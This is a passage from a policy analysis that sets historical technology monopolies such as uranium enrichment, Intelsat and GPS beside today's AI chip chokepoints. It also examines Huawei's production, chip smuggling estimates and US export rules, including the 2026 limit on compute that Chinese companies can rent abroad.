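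Those bilateral agreements left the fuel bank with almost nothing to do. Many members of Congress wanted to decide who received American uranium themselves, rather than leave it to an agency with Soviet members. Buyers generally found it simpler and no more expensive to deal directly with the manufacturer. The bank also did not reduce the superpowers' arsenals, which Eisenhower had hoped it would. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

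Countries without nuclear technology did get technical help from the agency, worth about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s, and a limited voice in its decisions. The original design gave the Board of Governors 23 seats. Five were for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a formula devised by India gave another five to the leading countries of other regions. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, could not amend the budget and could only send it back to the Board with recommendations.

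The IAEA outlived the American monopoly because governments gave it a different job. In the early 1960s the two superpowers found that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, most of the agency's inspections came from agreements with states that had promised not to build one. When the agency had the chance to distribute a scarce input, its largest supplier bypassed it, so its success as an inspector is weak evidence that an international body could distribute compute.

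### How the uranium monopoly ended

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and most reactors need 2% to 4%. Enrichment, the process of raising that share, was the chokepoint. Until the 1970s the US government was the only supplier of enrichment to non-communist countries, and it could set prices and conditions freely (Montange 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program*). The government sold the fuel but kept the technology secret.

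The United States also tried to keep other countries from building enrichment plants. In 1955 American objections ended talks between Britain and France on a French plant. When six European countries considered building one together, the United States discouraged them by offering plenty of enriched uranium at a low price. SIPRI concludes that such measures delayed the spread of enrichment but did not prevent it. France opened its own plant between 1964 and 1967, despite strong American opposition.

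Other countries shared the cost of enriching uranium. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which set up Urenco, a company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. The three governments oversee it through a joint committee in which each has a veto. France and several partners followed in 1973 with Eurodif. Both were negotiated institutions, founded largely to end their members' dependence on a single supplier. Around the same time the Soviet Union broke the monopoly by contracting to enrich uranium for France.

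American policy sped up the change. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new orders for uranium enrichment, which according to Montange forced foreign governments to build competing plants. It had also expected far more nuclear power stations than were built. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) report in *Uranium Enrichment* that its share of the market had fallen to 60% by 1983. The law required it to recover its costs, so it charged $140 for a unit of enrichment that foreign suppliers sold for $100 to $120.

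The United States was once the monopoly supplier of enriched uranium, but GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, describes an American nuclear industry that now depends largely on foreign supplies. The last American plant that could enrich uranium for national security purposes closed in 2013, and officials estimate that restoring and running that capability will cost about $140 billion through 2105. Russia's state nuclear company controls about 40% of the world market, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*.

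As suppliers multiplied, they began to compete on safeguards as well as price. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with material from a reactor that no outsider inspected. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors together with an enrichment plant and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. France agreed to sell plutonium plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States could no longer stop such deals by refusing to sell, so it pressured the buyers. Pakistan and Brazil did not give in, but South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection, did. South Korea gave up its plant, and Taiwan gave up an option to buy one from France.

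The United States therefore invited the other suppliers to London in 1975. Seven countries attended, including the Soviet Union, and the group grew to 15 in 1976. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its agreed export guidelines in 1978. The guidelines were informal and did not have the force of a treaty. Buyers protested against them, and SIPRI describes them as a one-sided attempt by technologically advanced countries to impose their aims on everyone else.

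While the United States was the only supplier, it could set export conditions alone. It needed an agreement among suppliers only when a buyer could buy from another country. The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines fit this pattern, since several countries make those machines.

### Intelsat and the need for a partner abroad

The United States gave other countries a real share of control over communications satellites from the start. In the early 1960s it was the only country that could launch a commercial system, and in 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build one. The Soviet Union also had rockets and satellites, but it stayed outside the American-led system and in 1971 set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

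A satellite above the Atlantic could earn money only if a ground station in Europe connected it to the telephone network. The state telephone authorities that ran Europe's networks could refuse to connect, and they already had undersea cables to carry their calls. Because the American satellite and the European ground station were useful only together, Comsat, the American satellite company, would have done much worse without an agreement than its technical lead suggested. The European governments also negotiated as a group, which made it harder for Washington to deal with them one at a time.

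The result was Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in August 1964 under an interim agreement. Each member paid a share of the cost based on its expected traffic and cast the same share of the votes. Comsat had 61%, Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them. New members could take up to 17% in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below

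61 × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

Most important decisions needed the largest member's share of the votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Comsat, the American member, started with 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. A simple majority rule would have let Comsat decide everything. With the higher threshold, it could block these decisions but needed some European votes to pass them, because adding Canada, Japan and Australia brought it only to 69.5%.

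The Europeans accepted an American majority partly because it was temporary. The interim agreement committed the members to work out permanent terms, and talks began in 1969. The permanent agreements, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its actual use of the system. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and a proposal could pass over the largest member's objections if all but three governors supported it. The agreements also created an assembly in which each government had one vote. Over the following years, an international staff took over management from Comsat. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

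The United States made these concessions while it still launched every Intelsat satellite, which suggests that the holder of a monopoly will sometimes bargain before losing it. The interim agreement had given the other members a date on which to reopen the terms, and by then the system depended on their ground stations and money.

The United States was less generous to countries that wanted to operate outside Intelsat. France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, but had no working rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the European case for an independent launcher, and the first Ariane rocket flew in 1979.

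Intelsat lasted for decades after the American monopoly ended, although competing satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables gradually weakened the case for a shared system. In 2001 its members turned it into a private company, leaving a small intergovernmental body to check that it kept serving countries that depended on it.

Countries without satellites gained a service they could not have built, part-ownership, and votes that grew with their use. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to what countries without compute are asking for, but the arrangement arose because the supplier could not run the service without them. The owner of an American data centre can train a model there without a foreign partner, though it may want foreign customers afterwards.

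### GPS and the signal that Europe could block

The Global Positioning System (GPS) needs no such partner. Its satellites broadcast the time and their positions, and a receiver calculates its own position from how long the signals take to arrive. The US military began developing the system in 1973. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere would be able to use GPS. The full system was running by 1995.

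The United States gave other countries the GPS signal for free but kept full control of it. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less precise, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 1994, it told the UN's civil aviation organisation that it intended to keep the service free for the foreseeable future and would give at least six years' notice before ending it. A country that rents compute might want a similar notice period. But the United States made the promise alone, and no neutral body could enforce it.

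GPS left little for an international institution to do. An additional receiver takes nothing away from other users, so nobody had to ration the signal, and users only had to receive it. Foreign governments could object to depending on the Pentagon, but they had nothing the United States needed to run the system.

A second supplier alone did not change this. Russia completed its own system, Glonass, in the mid-1990s, but it soon fell into disrepair, and the United States went on running GPS alone. The European Union's planned system, Galileo, had more effect. EU governments agreed in 2002 to fund its development, and the Europeans wanted to put an encrypted government signal on the same frequencies as a new American military signal. The United States might want to jam Galileo in a war to keep an enemy from using it, but if the two signals overlapped, it would also jam the signal its own forces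 used.

American officials first tried to discourage the EU's Galileo project, but in June 2004 the two sides signed an agreement. The EU changed the design of its signals so that the United States could jam one system without jamming the other. In return, the United States accepted Galileo, agreed to a common civilian signal that would let one receiver use both systems, and promised not to discriminate in trade. The first Galileo test satellite was launched at the end of 2005, and the service opened in 2016. Europe therefore obtained the agreement with a funded plan, more than ten years before it had a working rival to GPS.

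China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 but had little access to the sensitive parts of the project. It put its main effort into its own system, BeiDou, which reached global coverage in 2020. The countries that run navigation systems now coordinate through a voluntary UN-backed committee, set up in 2005. Competition protects users more than any rule does, because a modern phone can switch between several systems and no single government can easily cut it off.

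### What the supplier needed from others

The dates count against the idea that a holder bargains only after it has lost its monopoly.

| Input | Offer or agreement | Rival supply |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Baruch Plan, 1946 (refused) | First Soviet test, 1949 |
| Enriched uranium | IAEA, 1957 | Soviet and European suppliers, 1970s |
| Communications satellites | Intelsat, 1964 | First Ariane launch, 1979 |
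| Satellite navigation | US-EU agreement, 2004 | First Galileo services, 2016 |

In every row, the United States negotiated before the rival supply arrived. It proposed the Baruch Plan and reached the agreement on Galileo partly because it expected a rival. That expectation explains Intelsat less well, since no commercial competitor was close in 1964.

What the United States needed from other countries explains more. It wanted them not to build nuclear weapons and could not ensure this alone, so it proposed the Baruch Plan and later the IAEA. It needed ground stations for its satellites, so it gave the stations' owners votes. It needed nothing from GPS users and gave them no say until the Europeans were in a position to interfere with a military signal. If this pattern holds, a country that supplies compute might set up an institution well before it has a competitor, but mainly with countries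 that can withhold something it needs or harm it. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and it has reason to want Chinese restraint with dangerous models. It needs much less from most countries without compute, and the fuel bank's history suggests that such countries would get their chips through bilateral deals even if a universal body existed.

The evidence is thin. The United States is the supplier in all four rows, and three of the agreements or offers date from the Cold War, when it wanted allies and feared losing them to Moscow. It might have shared less if it had been less worried. The cases also favour technologies that somebody tried to share. The United States has never exported its F-22 fighter, which Congress barred from foreign sale in 1997, and no institution gives other countries a share of it. Including many such cases would make dominant suppliers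 look much less willing to negotiate.

The US government owned its enrichment plants and the GPS satellites, so a president could promise uranium or a free signal without asking a company. To pledge chips, the government would have to buy them from Nvidia or compel Nvidia to supply them. Comsat is a closer parallel because it had private shareholders, but Congress created it to provide satellite communications and kept some influence over it. Nvidia already has customers in many countries and an interest in selling to more, so some countries may get chips without an international institution.

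Unlike uranium, chips lose their value. The 5,000 kilograms of uranium that Eisenhower's government pledged would still fuel reactors today. If holders gave 5% of the world's compute to an international bank, and the world's stock then tripled each year as it did in 2025, the bank's share would fall to about 0.6% after two years. The bank would need new contributions every year, and the holders could stop giving them, so a country that relied on the bank would still depend on the holders' goodwill.

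The United States also controls chips less completely than it controlled enrichment, but even then it bought much of its uranium ore abroad, especially from Canada and from Belgium, which ruled the Congo. It brought Belgium, Australia, South Africa and later Portugal into the small group that drafted the IAEA's statute because they produced uranium, and Belgium and Portugal got a Board seat that they held in turns. The Netherlands is in a stronger position than Belgium was, because prospectors soon found uranium in many other countries, while nobody has yet matched ASML's best machines.

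## Whether the chip chokepoints will last

Chinese engineers are trying to match ASML's machines, and all four views depend on how long that takes. The holders of the chokepoints can ignore everyone else, cut off a buyer together, or enforce a treaty by withholding chips, but only until other suppliers can replace them. For countries without compute, new suppliers would reduce the risk of a cut-off but make a treaty on dangerous AI harder to enforce.

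### Who gains by waiting

A country that controls a chokepoint can put off bargaining if it expects to stay in control, since next year's terms will be just as good. If it expects to lose control, it has a reason to settle the rules now, and its rival has a reason to delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States and China divide benefits worth 100 a year. While the chokepoints hold, the United States gets 75 and China gets 25, the same split as between the lone supplier and its buyer. Once China can supply itself, each gets 50.

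If American control lasts three more years and the two sides bargain afresh every year, over ten years the United States can expect

3 × 75 + 7 × 50 = 575

That is 57.5 a year on average, which leaves China 42.5. The United States would like to lock in 75 a year for ten years, but China has no reason to sign such a deal for less than 42.5 a year. So a declining holder cannot simply extend today's terms. It can accept worse ones in return for something that waiting would not bring, such as avoiding a dangerous race. A gain of 10 a year for the two sides to share would make a deal possible, but only if their expectations are not too far apart.

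| How long each side expects American control to last | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Deal possible with 110 to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect 3 years | 57.5 | 42.5 | Yes |
| US expects 10 years, China expects 3 | 75 | 42.5 | No |
| US expects 3 years, China expects 10 | 57.5 | 25 | Yes |

The prospects for negotiation are worst when both governments are confident about their own chip prospects, and the United States and China may be close to that point now. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire uses forecasts of a widening gap to argue against selling chips to China. Huawei, however, aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). If each government believes its own side's forecasts, both will prefer to wait rather than negotiate.

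An early deal would also have to last as China grows stronger. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later to demand new terms. Intelsat eased this problem by tying votes to use, so members whose traffic grew could gain influence without leaving. An agreement on compute could similarly tie quotas to production, but the United States would then be agreeing in advance to a smaller share for itself as China's share of production grew.

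Control over AI compute could end if China makes enough chips of its own, if developers come to need far fewer chips, or if chips already made spread beyond the reach of those who hold the chokepoints.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestically made AI compute, so its output is a fair guide to the country's. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, compares the two companies' output in H100-equivalents. Because high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, it calculates how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support in 2026.

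| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are much faster and match 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output provides just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The share could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

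Chinese firms stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch AI therefore also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone. In that case, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. This gap is the product of two factors.

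| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese memory only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per unit of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total output of compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In the forecast, Chinese memory makers close most of their gap in two years, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. The forecast assumes that CXMT goes from starting 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 to starting 100,000 a month in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output at first and 65% later, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that Nvidia's new chips perform roughly as planned.

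Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would be a huge increase, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

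Analysts have underestimated Huawei's production before. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year, and thought it might make fewer. Epoch AI, which published their article, now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. But an error of the same size in the 2026 forecast would still leave Huawei below 8% of Nvidia's output.

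### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger provides a separate check on these estimates. Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to calculate how much heat it could remove, and hence how much electricity the site could use. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they then compared the power figure with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators, and used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

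| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power available to the computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2* (both 2026). Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, the American site. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million a year earlier.

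Electricity and buildings do not limit China's AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, where the company Envision built the first 120 megawatts in under a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the cost at a fifth of what comparable American projects cost. China therefore has the power and space to run inefficient chips if it can get enough of them.

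Even Horinger is probably not evidence that China can do without foreign chips. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei has since lost access to those processors and is using up its stock of the memory, so its next large sites will be a better test of what China can build alone.

### Where Huawei comes closer

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips through a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system will link 8,192. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area. But distant chips in the 8,192-chip system have to share connections, so software must keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

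DeepSeek's recent experience is stronger evidence. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950DT to serve a large number of users of its V4.1 Flash model. It also published the code. An analyst cited in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said this should save other Chinese firms much of the work of adapting their models. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 adds, in *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, that a full online service needs components beyond this code.

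Huawei's 950DT has only 17% of the peak computing speed of Nvidia's GB200 but half its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth matters more than computing speed when a model writes an answer word by word. At that task, the 950DT now does about 30% as much work as a GB200 with the same response time, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Processing users' prompts and training new models depend mainly on computing speed, and the 950DT processes prompts at about a third of the GB200's rate.

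A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates what Huawei's chips can do for inference. In Epoch AI's count of memory bandwidth instead of operations, Huawei's output with Chinese memory rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. China may be able to run its own AI services without foreign chips well before it can train frontier models without them. In that case, an embargo would threaten its future models more than the AI services its hospitals and banks use.

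Training on Chinese chips has begun too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a new data centre (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would roughly match Horinger's current capacity. They would also make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba want Huawei's chips as well.

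### Lithography, and a way around it

SMIC has to make Huawei's processors with DUV lithography, and Epoch AI expects it to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC through 2030. China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts current Chinese production at only five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

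China also has a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but James reports that it has made no chips. In October a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that work on such machines was under way but gave no date. That autumn the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that produces just over 15 watts, which it hopes to commercialise in three to five years. The light source is only one part of the machine, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that even the 125 to 150 watts in an early series of ASML machines was far too little for mass production.

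Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It introduced the method this year in phone chips, which are small, and plans the first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of flaws would leave

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%

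of chips measuring 800 square millimetres in working order. A stack of two needs both layers to work. Without sorting out the bad layers first, Huawei would get working stacks about 49% of the time with the phone chips and less than 2% of the time with the large ones. Export controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding the layers together, so this route is open to China. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser layers two years earlier.

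By 2030 it should be fairly clear whether a rival supply is ending the holders' control. A Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine producing chips in volume would break the tightest chokepoint. Without one, the main indicator will be Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. If that is still in the low single digits, the chokepoints will probably last into the 2030s. Anything above 20% would exceed even Epoch AI's optimistic case. Large Chinese exports would also matter, because they would give other countries another supplier.

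### Needing less compute

Export controls limit chips, but governments mostly care about what AI models can do. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm Rhodium Group, judges that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors but rates their AI models as equal to China's. That rating may be generous to China, since Rhodium Group itself calls the models China is spreading "near-frontier", and American developers may have stronger unreleased ones. Still, China has come close to matching American models with a small fraction of the world's compute.

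Suppose, as before, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's present model after

log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 years

without getting a single extra chip. By then the leader would have used the same methods to build something better. Lower requirements therefore end the holders' control over any particular ability, but they need not end the holders' lead. The United States might be content with that if its main concern is staying ahead. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands would fail.

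For the contest between states, researchers should measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by 2030. If the lag is still short while Huawei's output stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's, control of chips gives the United States less power than the chip counts suggest. The comparison would have to include chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, or it would exaggerate how efficiently those developers use compute. For a treaty, the useful figure is the least compute anyone has used to train a model that can do serious harm. If a few hundred chips are enough by 2030, refusing to sell large numbers of chips won't prevent someone from training such a model.

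### Chips already beyond the holders' reach

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of how many reached China by the end of 2025, one from evidence that chips left legal supply chains and one from evidence of sales inside China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For example, if the known cases really brought in 100,000 chips and a quarter of all smuggling was detected, the true total would be 400,000. Epoch AI used a quarter as its middle guess, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10%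 to 80%. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each sells in a year, with an allowance for buyers who didn't use a middleman. Its median was about 700,000. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the first. Both sets include some very high values, so averaging them raised the combined median to 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

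China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of its compute at the low end of the smuggling estimate, a third at the median and over half at the high end.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. ChinaTalk reached 452,000 by extending an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same work. Trade records are a better check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per chip in the largest American indictment, the difference would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) also found diverted chips in public records,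 and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

The median estimate of smuggled chips equals three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the smuggled chips were all in one place, they could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days, but they are spread among many buyers. They will soon matter less in the race for the lead, because the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Four more years at that rate would increase it more than a hundredfold. The smuggled chips would still matter just as much to a treaty that set a fixed limit on training.

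Evidence about dispersal will be the hardest to get by 2030, because the current estimate depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. A chip registry with routine location checks would replace much of that guess with a count. Without one, analysts could watch whether the mismatch in trade records grows and whether the five American companies that own most of the world's compute start selling their older chips to untracked buyers.

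## Whether the United States has been able to dictate terms

If the chip chokepoints last into the 2030s, the United States has years to use them. It has been trying to do so since October 2022, so its record is a fair test of whether a country that controls chokepoints can set terms alone. A country dictates terms if others comply and get nothing in return.

| Date | American decision | Other parties' role |
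|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China | Washington acted first, and allies followed on machines in 2023 |
| October 2023 | Covers more chips and more countries | Washington acted alone |
| January 2025 | Publishes the Diffusion Rule, with limits for most countries | Washington acted alone |
| May 2025 | Drops the Diffusion Rule | Companies and allies had protested |
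| October 2025 | Pauses the expansion of its export control list | China paused new rare-earth controls in exchange |
| December 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Nvidia had argued for selling to China |
| November 2026 | Restricts the compute that Chinese companies can rent abroad | Washington acted alone |

The United States has tended to tighten its controls alone and to loosen them when others objected or offered something. Buyers had no say in the first two rounds, which fits Gretzinger's forecast that holders of compute will not need to negotiate. The second round, set out in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. It also extended the controls to Middle Eastern countries and to the overseas operations of Chinese companies,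 according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a reposted news report that describes both changes.

### A chip quota for most of the world

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Its stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving places that accepted security conditions access to the best American chips and models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). The rule sorted the world into three groups, according to Mondaq.

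| Group | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly allies in Western Europe and East Asia | Largely exempt |
| Middle | Most US trading partners | Up to 50,000 H100-equivalents per country until 2027 |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Existing bans continue |

For countries in the middle group, orders of up to 1,700 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap, which a country could double through an agreement with Washington. A company from one of these countries could buy more if it passed a security review, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. American cloud companies with the equivalent approval had to keep at least half their compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

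These limits were generous for most countries but tight for a frontier developer. With 50,000 H100s, a country could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, but Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents, has six times as many. Mondaq explains that the aim was to keep middle-group countries at least a year behind the most advanced models.

The Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to dividing compute among the world's countries, which neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization attempts. The United States wrote it alone, and the countries in the middle group learned their quotas when the rule was made public. Their governments could still negotiate for more chips by offering security guarantees.

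The US government never enforced the rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its terms, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Poland and Israel resented being in the middle group. Chip and cloud companies expected to lose sales, and critics warned that the caps would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers.

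It is hard to say how much the foreign complaints mattered. The new administration was already undoing much of its predecessor's AI policy, and it preferred to negotiate chip sales country by country. That same month Trump visited the Gulf, where Mondaq expected large chip deals with G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The rule would have kept both companies from placing such orders. Because it was never tested, nobody knows whether a worldwide quota would have worked. The episode does suggest that, in American politics, a rule that costs American companies sales may not last long enough for other countries to test it.

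### The limit on rented compute

With the rule dropped, companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers, who could not legally buy the same chips at home. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to the White House's statement that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

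On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap, which took effect three days later. The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and just after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

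The main provision concerns data centres anywhere in the world. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

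989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

H100s, or roughly 750. They would cost about $26 million new.

A set of 760 H100s is enough to run about 20 copies of Kimi K3 but far too small to train a frontier model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on those chips. The rule counts data centres together if they share computing work, so a developer could not avoid the limit by renting just under it at each of forty sites and training one model across them. The developer could still use small unconnected sites to answer users' questions. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online.

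The rule also applies to chips that have already been sold. A Malaysian operator that bought chips legally needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works because chips age and operators need to replace them, so it is weaker against an operator content to run its existing chips until they wear out.

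A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report listing the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity, the destination and the ultimate owners. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's country groups and its controls on model weights.

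Those reports resemble the chip registry that Belfield and others want a treaty to create. The United States has ordered part of such a registry in five countries without negotiating with any of them. But the reports go to Washington and would do nothing to reassure China about American training runs, which is half the purpose of the registry in the treaty proposals.

Doubts about its legal basis and difficulties with enforcement could weaken the rule. Fedasiuk recounts that in the mid-2000s the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded that the department had no authority to license computing power located overseas. The department now takes the opposite view, although Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past data centre deals contestable. Fedasiuk is more concerned about enforcement, since officials will have to find out who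 ultimately owns the customers of data centres around the world.

### What China can withhold

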